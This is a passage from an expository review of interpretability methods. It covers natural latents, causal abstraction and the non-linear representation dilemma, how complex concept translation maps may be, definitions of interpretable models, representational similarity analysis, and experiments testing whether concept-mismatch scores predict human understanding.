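bits, where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

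The guarantee can be almost useless when the evidence is noisy. Suppose half of all borrowers are reliable, and the bank has two independent references for each, both right 90% of the time. One reference leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a borrower is reliable, so the limit is 0.94 bits for a concept that contains only 1 bit. If each part of the evidence consists of nine such references, the uncertainty falls to about 0.005 bits and the limit to about 0.01.

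The theorem requires both observers to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but people often want an AI model explained because it predicts something better than they do. The theorem also doesn't apply to the parts of the world that have no natural latent. Where it does apply, it shows that a translation exists but sets no limit on how complicated the translation is.

Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to expect shared concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear its name. Researchers find many human concepts inside neural networks, and Huh and colleagues (2024) suggest that different networks converge on similar internal representations. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that the shared concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell don't measure the two errors in a trained model,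 and their only numerical example is the coin.

### How complicated the translation may be

Almost any model can appear to use almost any concept if the translation from its activations to concepts is complicated enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, a standard way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the state that stands for one variable from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

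By their theorem, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer of the network keeps different inputs distinct and, for each possible output, has some state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm to fit.

Sutter and colleagues found that a network can match an algorithm even if it can't do the task. They tested language models on sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary, with an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. A flexible map gave a 100% match on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

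*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that its own account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm has the same problem unless the translation is limited. At the opposite extreme, any circuit is a valid interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The translation is then trivial, but the explanation is as long as the circuit, so it is just as unhelpful. The optimisation problem therefore needs a third cap, on the length of the translation map.

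How tight this cap must be depends on the number of labels. Suppose a human concept is unrelated to a network's state, so that people's yes-or-no labels for n examples are like fair coin tosses. A given map matches all the labels with probability 2^−n. There are at most 2^m maps of m bits, so the chance that any of them matches is at most 2^(m−n). For a 100-bit map, 120 labels reduce this chance to at most about one in a million. A map with 100,000 parameters of 16 bits each would need more than 1.6 million labels for the same guarantee. At five seconds per label, the labeling would take one person over a year of full-time work.

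Restricting the map to linear functions helps but isn't sufficient, because in a layer with 4,096 activations, a linear map can usually fit any labels for up to 4,097 examples. Testers also need to try the map on new examples, preferably of a different kind. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new.

Even a short map that works on every example can be misleading, because the map itself may compute the concept. If a layer only stores an applicant's income and debts, the map `debts>0.4*income` gives the 40% rule's answer every time, although the layer hasn't compared the two numbers. To show that the network has the concept, a tester needs a map simpler than a program that computes the concept from the input. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend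 deciding case by case.

### Checking a model through its concepts

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, build the translation and the reader into the definition of interpretability. A model m is interpretable to a person with reasoning h if some translation τ satisfies

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. The person can translate the input into familiar terms and work out the answer, or let the model work it out and translate that, and should get the same result both ways. If this happens for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable, so the share of failures could serve as a mismatch score.

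Checking every input is usually impossible. There are about 10^30 possible pictures made of 100 black or white pixels. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, there are only 1,024 combinations to check. Barbiero and colleagues prove that verification can be shortened this way only if such a set of concepts exists and each concept has a sound translation. A translation is sound if it applies to the same objects as the original name. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not, because a red apple isn't the number one.

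The difficult assumption is that the concepts contain everything relevant. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the paper, argued a year later in defence of leakage that real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, checking all combinations of the 22 bird concepts would verify only part of what the leaky model does.

### Similarity scores

Another approach compares whole sets of concepts without matching them one by one. In representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, people rate how different the objects in each pair are. Researchers calculate the distance between the machine's representations of the same two objects, and correlate these distances with the ratings.

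In the earlier example of four objects, suppose people see a red circle and a blue square as further apart than two objects that differ only in colour or only in shape. On a graph with colour on one axis and shape on the other, the four objects form a square. One machine might store this graph, and a second might store it rotated by 45 degrees, so that both of its numbers for each object mix colour and shape. A third might store only the exclusive-or of colour and shape.

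| What the machine stores | Information about colour and shape in each number | Similarity score | Lowest EMPIDA of each number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and shape | 1 bit about one, 0 about the other | 1 | 0 |
| The same, rotated | 0.5 bits about each | 1 | ½ |
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits about each | −1 | ½ |

Rotation doesn't change distances, so the second machine gets a perfect similarity score, although neither of its numbers can accurately be called "colour" or "shape". The exclusive-or scores lower because it gives a red circle and a blue square the same value. A high similarity score therefore suggests that a simple translation might exist, but it doesn't show that the machine's individual concepts have the right names.

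### Whether the scores predict understanding

A mismatch score is useful as a constraint only if people understand explanations better when it is low. Marconato and colleagues expect this but don't consider alignment sufficient, since a reader who is inattentive or given too much information can misinterpret perfectly aligned concepts. They also don't consider it strictly necessary, because people often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and concepts that never appear in an explanation needn't be aligned.

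The evidence for leakage scores comes from tests on models rather than on readers. Parisini and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 between leakage scores and the accuracy a model loses when true concepts replace its own, which a computer can calculate without anyone reading an explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga uses similar measures to defend leakage, and argues that claims about its effect on interpretability can't be refuted until someone defines interpretability in a measurable way. Makonnen and colleagues tested their score mainly on synthetic data.

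The AlphaZero study tested whether people could learn a machine's concepts. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed both filters, so their results can't show whether concepts with better scores were easier to learn.

An experiment could settle the question for a particular score. Researchers could train 20 versions of the bank's network that make the same decisions as often as possible but differ in how closely "unstable employment" matches its ordinary meaning. Readers would receive the same explanation for every version and predict each version's decisions on new applicants, following Hase and Bansal's rules. With 20 versions, the correlation between mismatch and accuracy would have to be below about −0.44 to be significant at the 5% level.

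The bank could use the same experiment to choose its threshold. If readers' accuracy fell steadily from 90% with no mismatch to 80% with a 20% mismatch, a bank that wanted 85% accuracy could allow a 10% mismatch. The 5% threshold would then be stricter than necessary for these readers, though a different group might need a stricter one.
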